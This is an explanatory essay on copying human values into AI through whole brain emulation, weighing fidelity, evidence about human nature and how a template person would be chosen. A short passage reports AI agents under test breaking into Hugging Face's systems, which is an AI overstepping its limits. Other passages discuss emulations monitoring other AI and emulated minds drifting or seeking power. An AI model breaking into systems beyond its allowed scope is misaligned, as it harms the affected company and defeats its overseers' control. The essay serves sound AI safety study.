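# Copying human values into artificial minds by brain emulation: whether they are worth copying and how exact the copy must be

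## What a brain emulation is and why it might inherit human values

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. It is also called a whole brain emulation, mind upload or "em". The person whose brain the model copies is called the original. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the models closest to being emulations are of worms and flies.

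*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Some people hope to use emulations to study how perception, memory and decisions come about, and clinicians could test treatments on them. Others hope for AI that shares the brain's design and is therefore easier to align with human values.

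Engineers do not know how to write human values into a machine, but a human brain already holds some. If a copy of the brain keeps them, nobody has to write them down or even understand how the brain stores them. The template is the set of values that the makers want a copy to reproduce, or the person who holds those values. The idea of copying values this way still has backers. According to Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*, 60 experts met in Berkeley in May 2024 to discuss whether emulation and other brain technology could help to align advanced AI.

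### How an emulation would be made

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described brain emulation as scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model. Zanichelli and colleagues added a stage before the scan, in which researchers would record as much of the living brain's activity as they can, because a map of which neurons connect does not show how fast and how strongly they respond. This is hard to do in humans because scanners outside the skull cannot pick out single neurons, and recordings from inside it happen only in clinical settings and cover tiny volumes.

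The scan destroys the brain. After the person died, technicians would preserve the tissue, either with chemical fixatives or by vitrification, which turns it into a kind of glass. They would cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software would line up the images and trace every fibre from slice to slice, and people would correct its mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and the connections between them. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough for this is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, and when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, people had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. The data for a whole human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

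Modellers then have to turn the map into a working simulation. They choose a level of detail, which could be anywhere from whole brain regions to neurons to molecules. At the level of neurons, each cell gets equations for when it fires and each connection gets a strength. The model also needs learning rules, which determine how experience changes neurons and their connections. Without them it would be a frozen emulation, able to react but not to learn. Electron microscopy shows few of the molecules that determine these properties, so modellers would have to infer many of the properties from the brain's structure. Zanichelli and colleagues count that inference among the field's unsolved problems.

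A running model also needs a body, either a robot or a simulated body in a simulated place, to supply sights and sounds and turn its output into speech and movement. Bostrom thought a crude version of this would be easy compared with the rest of the work. Zanichelli and colleagues add that the model would need some equivalent of the hormones and other signalling molecules that reach the brain from the body. They are probably right where values are concerned, because hunger, fear and affection all partly involve the body.

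Brain emulation does not require a theory of how thinking works. On Bostrom's account, the modellers must understand the brain's components but can copy their arrangement without understanding it. This makes the method attractive to people who despair of specifying values by hand. It also means that the modellers could finish the emulation without knowing where in it the values are, or whether they were copied.

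### What does not count as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues separate emulation from simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as its target from the same inputs, while an emulation must do so through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions and answer well on subjects the diary covers. But it would most likely make something up if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, whereas an emulation would either recall the event or report no memory of it. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, or the writer's values. The model might condemn theft in the writer's own words and still be useless for predicting what the writer would do with a chance to steal.

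*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares emulation with two routes to advanced AI that don't copy a particular person. Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, borrows principles from the brain. AI built from the ground up uses algorithms that programmers devise themselves. The line between the two is unclear. Bostrom lists artificial neural networks among the techniques inspired by the brain, while Eth treats machine learning as the route to AI built from the ground up. The line between brain-inspired AI and emulation is also unclear. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's (2014) post *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a continuum between drawing useful principles from brains and copying them in detail.

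Eth, following Bostrom, argues that systems in the middle of that continuum are the least safe. In his view, the more a system resembles a brain, the messier it is and the harder it is to align with any values its makers might choose. It starts to have compassion and other human values of its own only when the resemblance is very close. Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, with expected safety falling as similarity to the brain increases and then climbing steeply near the end. The curve is based on his judgement rather than measurements, and nobody knows how near the end the climb begins. If it begins very late, a project that stops at 95 per cent of an emulation may have built something less safe than if it had not drawn on the brain at all.

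### Values, fidelity and value preservation

A person's values are what they care about and would act on. For example, a bookkeeper at a housing charity might want the tenants to keep their homes, like people to think she is careful, and refuse to hide a loss if the director asked her to. Her values also include how she revises those concerns on reflection. She might once have rounded small debts up, then stopped after thinking about who paid the difference.

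Fidelity is how closely an emulation matches her, in internal detail or in behaviour. Suppose a copy has lost her French and her sense of smell but still balances the books as well as she does. Its fidelity is imperfect, but it is an economically functional emulation, meaning it can do a human job well enough to be worth running. If it still refuses to hide the financial loss, that part of her values has survived the damage. Another copy might match her on ten thousand ordinary days and then hide a loss the first time it was sure nobody would find out.

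Value preservation means that the copy's values differ from the original's by no more than a stated tolerance, including in rare and high-stakes situations. The charity might set a tolerance that lets the copy be a little curter with tenants than she is but allows no difference over theft. Averaging the difference over her working days would be the wrong measure, because she could steal undetected on so few days that a copy that stole on all of them would barely change the average.

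Bostrom made a similar distinction between three grades of emulation. A "high-fidelity emulation" would have all the knowledge, skills, capacities and values of the original. A "distorted emulation" could do mostly the same intellectual work, but its dispositions would be significantly non-human in some ways. A "generic emulation" would be something like an infant, able to learn but without adult memories or skills. He thought the first successful emulation would quite likely fall short of high fidelity.

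### Why emulation looked like the safer route

Bostrom discussed safety later in the same book, when he asked whether anyone should promote emulation research. He listed three "putative advantages" of emulation over other AI. People would understand an emulation's abilities better because they have long experience of human minds. The emulation would inherit human motives. The transition from human-level to far greater intelligence might also be slower, leaving more time to react.

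He doubted all three. He argued that we can know what a human mind can do without knowing how it will respond to attempts to enhance it, and that competent, safety-conscious engineers might build an AI whose response to changes was more predictable. He found no clear reason why progress would be slower, beyond the guess that emulations use computing power inefficiently. He wrote that inheriting human motives was "far from guaranteed", since capturing a person's "evaluative dispositions" might take very high fidelity, and that even a perfect copy might add little safety.

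*Superintelligence 27*, a 2015 post for an online reading group on the book, restates this passage as "Emulations would inherit human values" and adds that this might require higher fidelity than "making an economically functional agent". Bostrom wrote "motives" and made no comparison with paid work. The comparison is fair to the book as a whole, because his distorted emulations are copies that can work but have the wrong dispositions. The change from "motives" to "values" is harder to justify, because motives include envy and panic, which a faithful copy would also inherit.

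Bostrom also worried that developing emulations first would expose the world to two risks. AI built from scratch would eventually be more powerful than emulations, so the world would still have to face it afterwards. Emulations might make that later step safer, because they would be fast and numerous enough to keep up with the new AI, but he found it very unclear whether they would help enough. He feared, too, that a push for emulation would produce brain-inspired AI along the way, which would not have human motives by default. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops this last concern, arguing that others could use what emulation projects learn about the brain's algorithms to build dangerous AI.

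Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman had made a more hopeful case some years before the book. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on their joint work, Salamon argued that a world of emulations would be a better place to start from, though an unstable one, because emulated researchers would think faster than biological ones and could soon design other kinds of AI. She pointed out that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in building a nuclear bomb. If a project had a similar lead in emulation and ran its emulations at a thousand times human speed, they would have 4,000 years of working time to design safety measures. Their makers could also repeatedly restart the same person from the same saved state to test how that person behaves in a role, though she acknowledged that moral objections might rule this out.

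*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, a short conference abstract by Salamon, describes three ways emulation could make AGI safer. Existing psychology would help people choose candidates for emulation and design institutions for them before any emulation ran. Many copies of fast emulations could monitor later, less humanlike AI. And because emulations would get more thinking done per unit of computing power, they would have reason to build AI on theoretical understanding rather than brute force.

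The abstract also mentions an informal poll at a 2009 workshop, where the vast majority of an unrepresentative group of participants thought that emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a later survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, in which 46 per cent of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence picked emulation as one of the approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI, compared with none of the respondents from the 100 most cited AI authors.

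Salamon said little about values themselves. She said emulations "have our values" and would "maybe" care about keeping people intact, and she showed a slide of soldiers marching as she conceded the downsides. She was least sure that anyone could make emulation come first, since better hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience would also speed up brain-like AI. She also raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI might build the emulations. With fewer than 500 people working on brain emulation, it now looks more likely that AI will come first and build them.

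### The inheritance claim as an argument

Bostrom and Salamon both treat inherited values as a single advantage. It is really the end of a chain:

1. A person's values depend on how the person's brain is organised.
2. A close enough copy of that organisation has the same values.
3. Those values are good enough.
4. They stay good enough once the copy runs.

All four have to hold. If each has an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the whole argument has about a 41 per cent chance. Each can also fail on its own, for reasons unrelated to the others, as the bookkeeper example can illustrate.

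A person's honesty may depend partly on things outside her brain, such as the auditor who comes every spring, the colleagues who would be ashamed of her, and a body that sweats when she lies. To the extent that it does, even a perfect copy of her brain would lack some of her values. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether an emulation has to cover the whole body or can isolate the brain. Losing values this way is the least troubling of the possible failures, because the emulation's makers could in principle simulate the missing body and supply an auditor.

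The premise about copying has a different weakness. It is almost impossible to refute as it stands, because a defender could say that any copy with the wrong values was not close enough. The philosophical article *Everything and More* describes the goal of emulation as a functional isomorph of the original brain, a system organised to work in the same way, and notes that it would "by hypothesis" replicate the psychological features. The premise can guide a decision only when someone specifies a level of detail and gives a reason to think it sufficient. Eth offers part of a reason, which is that brains are resilient to small disturbances, so minor mistakes in the copy may be tolerable. But resilience in walking, talking and arithmetic doesn't show that honesty is equally resilient, so a copy of the bookkeeper could get every sum right and still have slightly different scruples.

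Even if the copy is exact, her values may be unfit for a powerful machine. She might be scrupulous about money but indifferent to people outside her own town, which does little harm in a bookkeeper but could do a great deal in a machine with power over millions. Better scanning would not help, because it would reproduce the indifference more exactly. Bostrom wrote that "Humans can be untrustworthy, selfish, and cruel," and human history supports him. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) doubt that choosing an exemplary person, such as Gandhi, would solve the problem. They would rather copy selected properties of the brain, including its capacity for cooperation, than a whole person.

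Finally, an emulation that starts with good values might lose them through value drift, a gradual change in an agent's values after it starts running. Mineault and colleagues note that even a pure replica might behave in unintended ways once it meets different inputs, as identical twins can lead very different lives. An emulation's inputs would be very different from a human's. It might have thousands of copies of itself for colleagues, and Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects competition for work to favour copies with some values over others. No human's character has had to last much beyond a century, but an emulation might live far longer by its own clock. In Salamon's scenario, the researchers' values must hold through 4,000 years of safety research, unless their makers keep resetting them. Bostrom's version, with a six-month lead and a speed-up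 of 100,000, comes to 50,000 years.

A change in the copy's values would not always mean that the copying had failed. The bookkeeper's values include the way she revises them, so a copy that came to care about strangers after long thought might be doing what she would have done. A copy could also betray people because of values it inherited. Bostrom worried about how a person would act when "tempted with an opportunity for world domination". If the original would have taken that opportunity too, the mistake was choosing that person to copy.

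The argument is about how a copy would behave, so it does not require the copy to be conscious or to be the same person as the original. Philosophers dispute whether it would be either. Even a copy that was neither could still refuse to hide the loss. Consciousness would matter only if human concern for others works through felt experience and a computer cannot have any. In that case the copy would behave differently from the original in some situations, and its makers would face the same problem as if they had left a hormone out of the emulation.

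## Judging whether human nature is good enough to copy

Even if the housing charity could copy its bookkeeper exactly, the trustees would still have to decide whether her values, or anyone's, are good enough to put in a machine. They would have to judge this by human values, since they have no others.

### Good by whose standard

Calling someone a good template can mean that she is good by our own standards, so that people would approve of what her copy would do if they thought about it carefully. It can also mean that she is good by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's approval. The difference matters when almost everybody agrees and is wrong. Aristotle defended slavery, and a panel of free Athenians would probably have approved him as a template.

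Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever people believe, which gives them an independent standard for judging human values. For them, copying a human is a gamble on how close those values come to the truth. The philosopher Sharon Street set out the reason for pessimism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection shaped what people care about, and it favoured attitudes that helped their ancestors reproduce, such as putting one's own children first. It would be a remarkable coincidence if those attitudes also matched moral facts that had no bearing on reproduction. Street concluded that realism is false. A realist can reply that people correct inherited mistakes about morality by reasoning, as they did with inherited mistakes about physics. If so, the ability to revise moral views through reasoning is the part of a person most worth copying.

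Some realists go further and hold that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover the moral truth and act on it. If so, an AI built from scratch would do just as well as one copied from a human brain. But a mind could know that suffering is bad without caring about it.

Anti-realists think there is no independent standard for judging human values. On this view, human values can still fall short, because people condemn a great deal of their own conduct. If the bookkeeper wishes she had less of a temper, a copy with the same temper falls short by her own standard. An anti-realist can ask what she would endorse if she knew more and had thought for longer, and then judge her present values against that. But the anti-realist cannot promise that the bookkeeper and the director would end up endorsing the same things.

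The trustees can look at the evidence before settling this dispute. On either view, they would want to know how people treat others when treating them well requires a sacrifice, and whether people correct themselves when they see they were wrong. Even if a template passes both tests, a realist has to worry that the whole species is mistaken, and an anti-realist about whose considered values the machine would serve.

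### What ordinary conduct shows

Economists usually measure generosity with the dictator game. An experimenter gives one person some money, often ten dollars, and lets her decide how much to give a stranger, who has no say. In *Dictator games*, Engel (2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred such experiments. On average people gave away about 28 per cent of the money. A little over a third gave nothing, about one in six split it equally, and about one in twenty gave it all away.

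Other results suggest that much of this giving comes from something other than concern for strangers. When the rules also let the player take money from the stranger, far fewer people give anything. Engel had found no significant effect of this option, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his analysis and found that it clearly reduces giving. A person who gives two dollars when she can only give, but nothing when she can also take, may mainly want to avoid choosing the meanest option. *Hyper altruistic behavior vanishes with high stakes* also reports that the most generous givers give less generously when more money is at stake.

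The most damaging result comes from an experiment that Winking and Mizer ran at bus stops in Las Vegas, which Robert Kurzban describes in his post *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* One accomplice stood nearby, talking on the phone. Another told a person waiting alone that he was late for a ride to the airport and offered the person $20 in casino chips. In some trials he added that they could split the chips with the man on the phone. None of the 60 people gave the man any chips. In their abstract, which Decision Science News reprinted, the researchers conclude that experiments may make people look substantially more generous than they are.

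Kurzban rightly warned against making too much of one study in one place. In a covert test in a Dutch city, half the people returned an envelope they could have kept, and laboratory versions of the test gave similar results. People may have returned the envelope because it belonged to somebody else, whereas the man on the phone had no claim to the chips.

The lost-wallet study fits this explanation. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Alain Cohn and colleagues had assistants hand in more than 17,000 wallets at the front desks of banks, hotels, museums and other places in 40 countries. The assistants said they had found the wallets in the street and had no time to deal with them. Each wallet was transparent, so the employee could see a shopping list, a key, the owner's business cards and, in some wallets, about $13 in local money. The researchers counted how many employees emailed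 the owner.

According to the University of Michigan, where some of the team worked, employees reported 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with money, and money raised the reporting rate in 38 of the 40 countries. The rate was 72 per cent for wallets with a larger sum, about $94, which the researchers tried only in the United States, Britain and Poland.

Self-interest would produce the opposite pattern. In the same three countries, employees were less likely to report a wallet with money in it when it had no key. A key is valuable only to its owner, so some employees must have cared about the owner's trouble. But this concern may not be the main reason more money meant more honesty. Survey respondents said that keeping a fuller wallet would feel more like stealing, and one of the researchers, Michel Maréchal, attributed the result to people's reluctance to see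 themselves as thieves. A copy that inherited this reluctance would be honest partly to protect its self-image, and it might become less honest if it found a way to take things that did not feel like theft.

The country rankings are less reliable than the effect of money. China came near the bottom when honesty was measured by emails to the owner, but an employee who locks a wallet in a drawer and waits for the owner may be just as honest as one who writes. When other researchers repeated the study there and also checked whether employees had kept the wallet safe for collection, they found much more honesty than the emails had suggested. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms*, which reports further experiments, makes the same general point in its title.

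Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of 1961 and 1962 are the best-known evidence for a darker view of human nature. An experimenter told each volunteer to give a "learner" an electric shock for every wrong answer, increasing the voltage each time, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. In the standard version, 62.5 per cent of the volunteers continued to 450 volts, about 500 times the proportion psychiatrists had predicted from a description of the procedure.

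That was one version of many. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 of them, with 740 volunteers, and found that 43.6 per cent went to the maximum overall. The rate varied enormously with the details:

| Version of the experiment | Volunteers who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gave the shocks while the volunteer read out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Standard version, with the learner crying out in the next room | 25 of 40 |
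| The volunteer held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| The learner was the volunteer's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
| The volunteer was free to choose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

The last row is the best evidence that few of these people wanted to hurt anyone. Researchers still disagree about why the others obeyed. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reviews the main explanations. Milgram thought that people who take orders enter an "agentic state", in which they stop feeling fully responsible for what they do. Some later researchers argue that the volunteers were "engaged followers" who believed in the experimenter's scientific purpose. A third explanation is that they dreaded a confrontation. About 11 per cent of volunteers completed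 the shocks when they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, compared with about 55 per cent when stopping meant a confrontation.

Grzyb and Dolinski defend Milgram's explanation. They have good evidence against the engaged-follower account, since people obeyed just as much when the experimenter presented the session as a commercial marketing test. They offer less against the third account, and the gap between 11 and 55 per cent is hard to explain without it.

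Someone approving an emulation would need to take different precautions depending on which explanation is right. If the original would do harm to avoid an awkward scene, her copy needs a way to refuse without facing anyone. If she would do harm for a cause she believed in, a way to refuse would not help, and her employers should worry about which causes she believes in. The top row of the table is the most troubling for either kind of person, because a copy working in an office would almost always be one step removed from the people it harmed.

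Newer experiments suggest that people have not become much less obedient. Grzyb and Dolinski ran a shortened version in Poland that stopped at 150 volts, and 36 of 40 volunteers reached the end. Of another 40, who had spent time teaching the learner before testing him, 31 did. That difference could be due to chance, although the experimenter had to prod the second group more often. Caspar tested about 800 volunteers in earlier studies, many of them under orders to give someone real shocks. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) reports that 27 disobeyed, 21 of them for the other person's sake. She also found that people felt less responsibility, and less empathy for the victim's pain, when they followed orders than when they chose freely. Her volunteers had agreed to take part in an experiment and may have trusted her not to allow serious harm, so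 her results probably overstate how many people would obey a criminal employer.

All of these experiments concern people who could have met in the street. Daniel Balliet and colleagues, in *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014), pooled 212 results and found a small to medium tendency to cooperate more with members of one's own group than with others. Nir Halevy and colleagues (2008) studied the motive by letting players spend money either to help only their own group or to help it and also hurt a rival group. Players spent most of the money on helping their group without hurting the rivals. Partiality in the laboratory therefore seems to be mostly favouritism, with little hatred, though a game over small sums is a poor guide to what people do in a war.

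The treatment of animals is harder to excuse. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in very poor conditions, yet most people who eat the meat would say they oppose cruelty. In an experiment by Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), people ate either dried beef or cashew nuts. Those who ate the beef then felt less obliged to show concern for animals and rated a cow's moral status lower. Their concern seems to have shrunk when it became inconvenient. Most discussions of emulation give this too little weight. A fast and powerful emulation would be dealing with creatures slower and weaker than itself, and the closest human precedent is how people treat animals.

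### The objection that humans are not benign

Critics of emulation argue from facts like these that a human is the wrong thing to copy. Tim Tyler puts it most bluntly in *Against Whole Brain Emulation*. He writes that human minds are not "particularly friendly or safe to be around", because they become angry and aggressive too easily, and that nobody will want intelligent machines that have psychotic breaks.

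Tyler's *Angelic Foundations* is mostly about engineering, and only a few lines concern whether human nature is good enough to copy. Tyler expects other kinds of intelligent machine to arrive long before emulation is feasible, and he thinks the brain is badly designed anyway, calling it "an unmaintainable mess". He would rather engineers built the best "angels" they can. He expects these future organisms to resemble people about as much as people resemble velvet worms, and he doesn't seem to mind. But he judges human minds unfriendly by human standards, and anyone who accepts that judgement should ask by what standard his angels would be better.

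Homicide rates offer a rough test of Tyler's claim about anger. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime counted about 5.8 homicides for every 100,000 people in 2021, so the chance that any one person kills someone in a given year is tiny. But the emulated researchers in Salamon's scenario, described earlier, live through 4,000 years of working time. At the average human rate, an emulation would have about a one in five chance of killing someone over that period. This estimate is crude, because a small minority commits most murders and a sensible project would not copy one of them. Still, a level of aggression that people tolerate in one another could be too high for an emulation that runs for thousands of years.

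The experiments above suggest that anger is less worrying than people's tendency to obey too readily and to pay little attention to anyone far away or unlike them. Only one of Milgram's volunteers went to the maximum shock when free to choose, and about half the employees in the wallet study went to some trouble for a stranger. These two faults are also harder to screen for than anger, since a copy that never lost its temper could have both.

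People also seek power, and it changes some of them. In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), James Madison argued that a constitution should set officials' ambitions against one another because nobody could count on the officials to be good. Outside checks also support much ordinary decency. In *The Blank Slate* (2002), Steven Pinker recalls that on the day the Montreal police went on strike in 1969, people robbed six banks and looted about a hundred shops. An emulation that controlled the only powerful machines might have no police or rivals to restrain it.

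However, most people in Montreal robbed nobody that day, and people wrote the city's laws. They make rules that bind themselves and vote for taxes that pay for the police. A copy of a person would inherit this willingness to accept limits, along with the faults that make it necessary. We can't tell from history whether the willingness would last in a mind with no equals, because people have always developed it among others who could retaliate.

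So the objection is a strong reason not to give an emulation unchecked power, but a much weaker one not to run it under supervision in a job that people already do. A charity that employs a human bookkeeper has already accepted the risks of human nature in that job. An exact copy of a person would add only the risks that come from being a copy, such as those of running faster or in greater numbers.

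### Compared with what?

Supporters of emulation can accept all of this and still argue that if a powerful machine will exist in any case, human values do not need to be good to be worth copying, only better than the other values it could be given.

Emulation looks best when compared with an AI whose goals are whatever its training happened to produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI alignment researcher, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future would contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals shaping it inherited human values in detail. He reasoned that human values have many parts and that losing one can ruin the rest. If a powerful AI had every human value except boredom, it might find the single best experience and replay it for ever. If it valued the outward signs of happiness but didn't care whether anyone felt happy, it might fill the universe with smiling machines.

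If Yudkowsky is right, copying even an unimpressive human would be far better than building a mind with arbitrary goals. The people at the bus stop who kept all the chips still had friends, got bored and would have hated a world without other people. A copy of any of them would have the whole set of human values without anyone having to list them.

Katja Grace doubts that human values are so fragile. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she compares them to faces. A human face is also complicated, and leaving out the nose would spoil it, yet machine learning systems have learned from examples, without a written definition, to generate faces that people cannot tell from photographs. An AI might learn human values in the same way, and any remaining errors might be no bigger than the differences between people's values.

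One weakness of the comparison is that an image generator produces typical faces, which are close to its examples. A system that searched for the most face-like image possible, by its own measure, could produce something no one would recognise as a face. Yudkowsky worries about AI that searches in this way for the best possible future. Whether he or Grace is closer to the truth depends partly on how hard future systems will push towards extremes, which neither of them could show in advance. If Grace is right, a human template offers less of an advantage, because engineers could get close enough to human values without copying anyone.

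A mind copied from a human could be cruel in ways that an AI with arbitrary goals would not. Such an AI would be indifferent to people and might kill them because they were in the way, but it would have no particular reason to torment them. Humans can hate and take revenge, and some enjoy it. A trustee who fears extinction above everything should still prefer the human template, but the choice is harder for one who fears deliberate cruelty on a vast scale, and much will depend on who the human is.

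Brain-inspired AI could have a human's abilities without a human's scruples, as Bostrom feared and Eth's curve implies. Mineault and colleagues favour copying selected properties, including the capacity for cooperation. Unlike copying a whole person, this could in principle leave out spite. But someone would have to find cooperation in the brain and separate it from everything it depends on. If anyone could do that reliably, it would greatly weaken the original argument for copying a whole person, which is that nobody knows how to specify values. Until then, an exact copy of a decent person looks like the better choice.

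Current language models are the most serious competition to emulation, because they already exist. They learned from books, letters and arguments in which people wrote down their values, so they contain a great deal of information about them. Sceptics of emulation add that developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a brain, and have put much more work into designing, aligning and testing it than anyone will have put into an emulation. On this view, it isn't obvious that humans are as trustworthy as the models, or that a perfect emulation would stay trustworthy in circumstances no human has faced.

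The point about inspection is mostly right. Because an emulation would run on a computer, its makers could also record the state of every simulated neuron, but they would have little idea what the record meant. Researchers have spent years learning to interpret language models, and many of these models also reason in text that people can read.

An incident in July 2026 suggests that inspection has not made the models trustworthy. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

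The agents were supposed to attack something in that test, so the incident is weaker evidence of how a model would keep a charity's books. Even so, breaking into a real company's systems would get most human employees sacked or arrested, and OpenAI did not prevent it, despite whatever it could see inside its models.

Neither language models nor emulations are clearly more trustworthy. Developers can inspect language models more easily, but the models have a serious break-in on their record. An emulation has no record, and people's long experience of one another would count in its favour only if the copy were close enough for that experience to apply. For a decision made now, the emulation's advantage in character is still hypothetical, unlike the models' advantage in inspection. If someone produced an exact copy of a carefully chosen person, it would be reasonable to trust that copy more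 than any current model with a task such as the charity's accounts, where the main requirement is to respect limits that everyone understands.

### If small differences in values matter

The fragility argument is the strongest reason to prefer a human template to arbitrary goals. In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what happens if we apply this argument to humans. By "deep atheism" he means the distrust he finds in Yudkowsky's writing, not only of God but also of nature and intelligence, since neither of these is good by default. The deeper kind would include distrust of other people.

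He reasons roughly as follows. Two sets of values can agree on nearly every ordinary question and still disagree about which outcome would be best. An agent powerful enough to pursue the best outcome would go where they disagree most, which is why an AI with almost the right values is supposed to be so dangerous. But people's values also differ, and may still differ after everyone has learned more and reflected for longer, because the values a person ends up with could depend on the ones she started with. So if small differences in values are disastrous when an agent has unlimited power, a human with that power would be a disaster for nearly everyone else.

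The bookkeeper and the charity's director both want tenants to keep their homes, and in twenty years at the charity they have hardly disagreed. But if each had a galaxy to arrange, she might fill hers with quiet, contented households, while he might fill his with people striving at difficult projects, and each might see the other's as a terrible waste.

Yudkowsky hoped that people have enough psychology in common for their values to converge. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wishes agreed. Carlsmith thinks this hope needs an argument. Someone who believes that an AI trained on human examples will reach worthless values after reflection has to explain why two humans won't reach values that are worthless to each other. Their shared biology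 makes it likely that their values would be closer to each other's than to an arbitrary AI's, but it doesn't show that they would be close enough.

Another way out is that some human values concern other people's freedom to live by their own. If the director gave the bookkeeper half of his galaxy because he thought she was entitled to her own idea of a good life, the difference between them would harm her much less. Many people hold such values, but they mostly practise toleration when the alternative is a fight, and Carlsmith's question is about someone who could win any fight. Dividing power so that nobody is in that position would help whatever the answer is, but it would help with any kind of AI, so it is a poor argument for emulation in particular.

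Carlsmith's conclusion depends on how fragile value is, which he does not claim to know. By his argument, supporters of emulation who say that value is extremely fragile can dismiss almost every other kind of AI, but they must also distrust nearly every human template. If they say that it is fairly robust, they can trust a decent stranger, but an AI that learned its values from human examples might also be good enough. The case for copying a person is strongest if value is moderately fragile, so that arbitrary goals would be ruinous but another human's values would be tolerable. This is plausible because people differ far less from one another than from a mind with random goals, but nobody has tested it at the extremes, since no human has ever been able to get everything he wanted.

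## Choosing whose brain to copy

An emulation copies one person, and people differ a great deal. Some players in the dictator game gave everything away, and some of Milgram's volunteers refused to keep giving shocks. The makers of an emulation could look for someone like this to copy. But they would have to identify such people and work out whether those people would behave as well with far more power than they have ever had.

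### Proposals for choosing

Eth would copy people who are "particularly intelligent and ethical" and have their emulations work on making other kinds of AI safe. He expects the first emulations to be more ethical than the average person anyway. He thinks more people would want to copy someone much better than themselves than someone much worse, and that the public would probably debate the choice while the technology was new. He admits that unethical people might have the means to get themselves copied. He also thinks this ethical advantage might disappear once emulations did ordinary jobs, because employers would pick the most profitable workers.

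His argument assumes that the public would have a say and could recognise an ethical person. He doesn't define "ethical" or explain how to measure it, beyond suggesting that psychology and psychiatry could help diagnose antisocial tendencies in an emulation.

Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, give a much fuller list of criteria, borrowing from how NASA chose its first astronauts and how geneticists chose donors for the Human Genome Project. Their candidate would be a volunteer aged 21 to 65, from anywhere in the world, with no serious brain injury and no conviction for violence. They would rule out people with certain psychiatric diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder, schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. They would also rule out members of the research team and their relatives, who might feel pressured to volunteer.

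They want someone who is kind, contented and averse to conflict. They favour five values from a standard list of ten types: concern for everyone's welfare, concern for the people one knows, achievement, independence and novelty. They would avoid people who care a lot about power or tradition. Because they expect an emulation to become superintelligent, they also want the first one to know AI research well. If possible, they would copy a team of AI safety researchers at once, in case one emulation behaved badly.

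Selection would have three stages. The project would advertise as widely as it could afford, then collect basic facts and a short essay from each applicant. Those who met the basic requirements would take a series of personality tests, which Feygin and colleagues would make "a bit long and tedious" to put off anyone who wasn't very interested. The finalists would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the budget allowed, so that the researchers could see what the finalists were really like and the finalists had time to change their minds.

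Much of this is sensible, especially the time to withdraw, but some of the criteria could do harm. Tedious tests would favor the people who most want to be copied, and they may be the wrong people to trust with it. Selecting for an aversion to conflict could also be risky, because many of Milgram's volunteers may have gone on giving shocks to avoid a confrontation. Feygin and colleagues chose achievement, independence and novelty because people who hold those values tend to be happier, but happy people are not necessarily honest.

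Neither proposal tests how a candidate treats people she has power over. The months of living together come closest, but the finalists would know the researchers were judging them. Feygin and colleagues want humanity to make the choice "as a global community", but in practice they leave it to the research team, and they don't say how the team should weigh a kind candidate against a more competent one. They also assume the emulation would be indistinguishable from the original. If the copy were slightly faulty, the best template might be someone whose good conduct came from several independent sources, such as sympathy, habit and religious conviction, so that losing one would not be disastrous.

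### Who would volunteer

People who want to be copied may not be typical. Early scanning would probably destroy the brain and could easily fail, so a living volunteer would have to accept a high risk of dying without being successfully copied. Someone willing to take that risk might be too willing to take others, including risks to people who had not agreed to them. This effect would be much weaker if technicians scanned only people who had already died, because those volunteers would give up very little. The project would then have to choose mainly among the old and the seriously ill.

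Some people who think emulations could come before other advanced AI worry about another selection effect that would begin after the copying. An emulation could try to make itself more intelligent by trial and error. It would make many copies of itself, alter each slightly at random, keep those that thought best and repeat the process. Nobody understands the brain well enough to choose only helpful alterations, so most would do damage, and every improvement would leave behind mentally broken copies. Emulations that found this horrifying would refuse to do it, so those that could bear it would become the most capable. If a project had copied ten gentle people and one callous one, the callous one might end up in charge.

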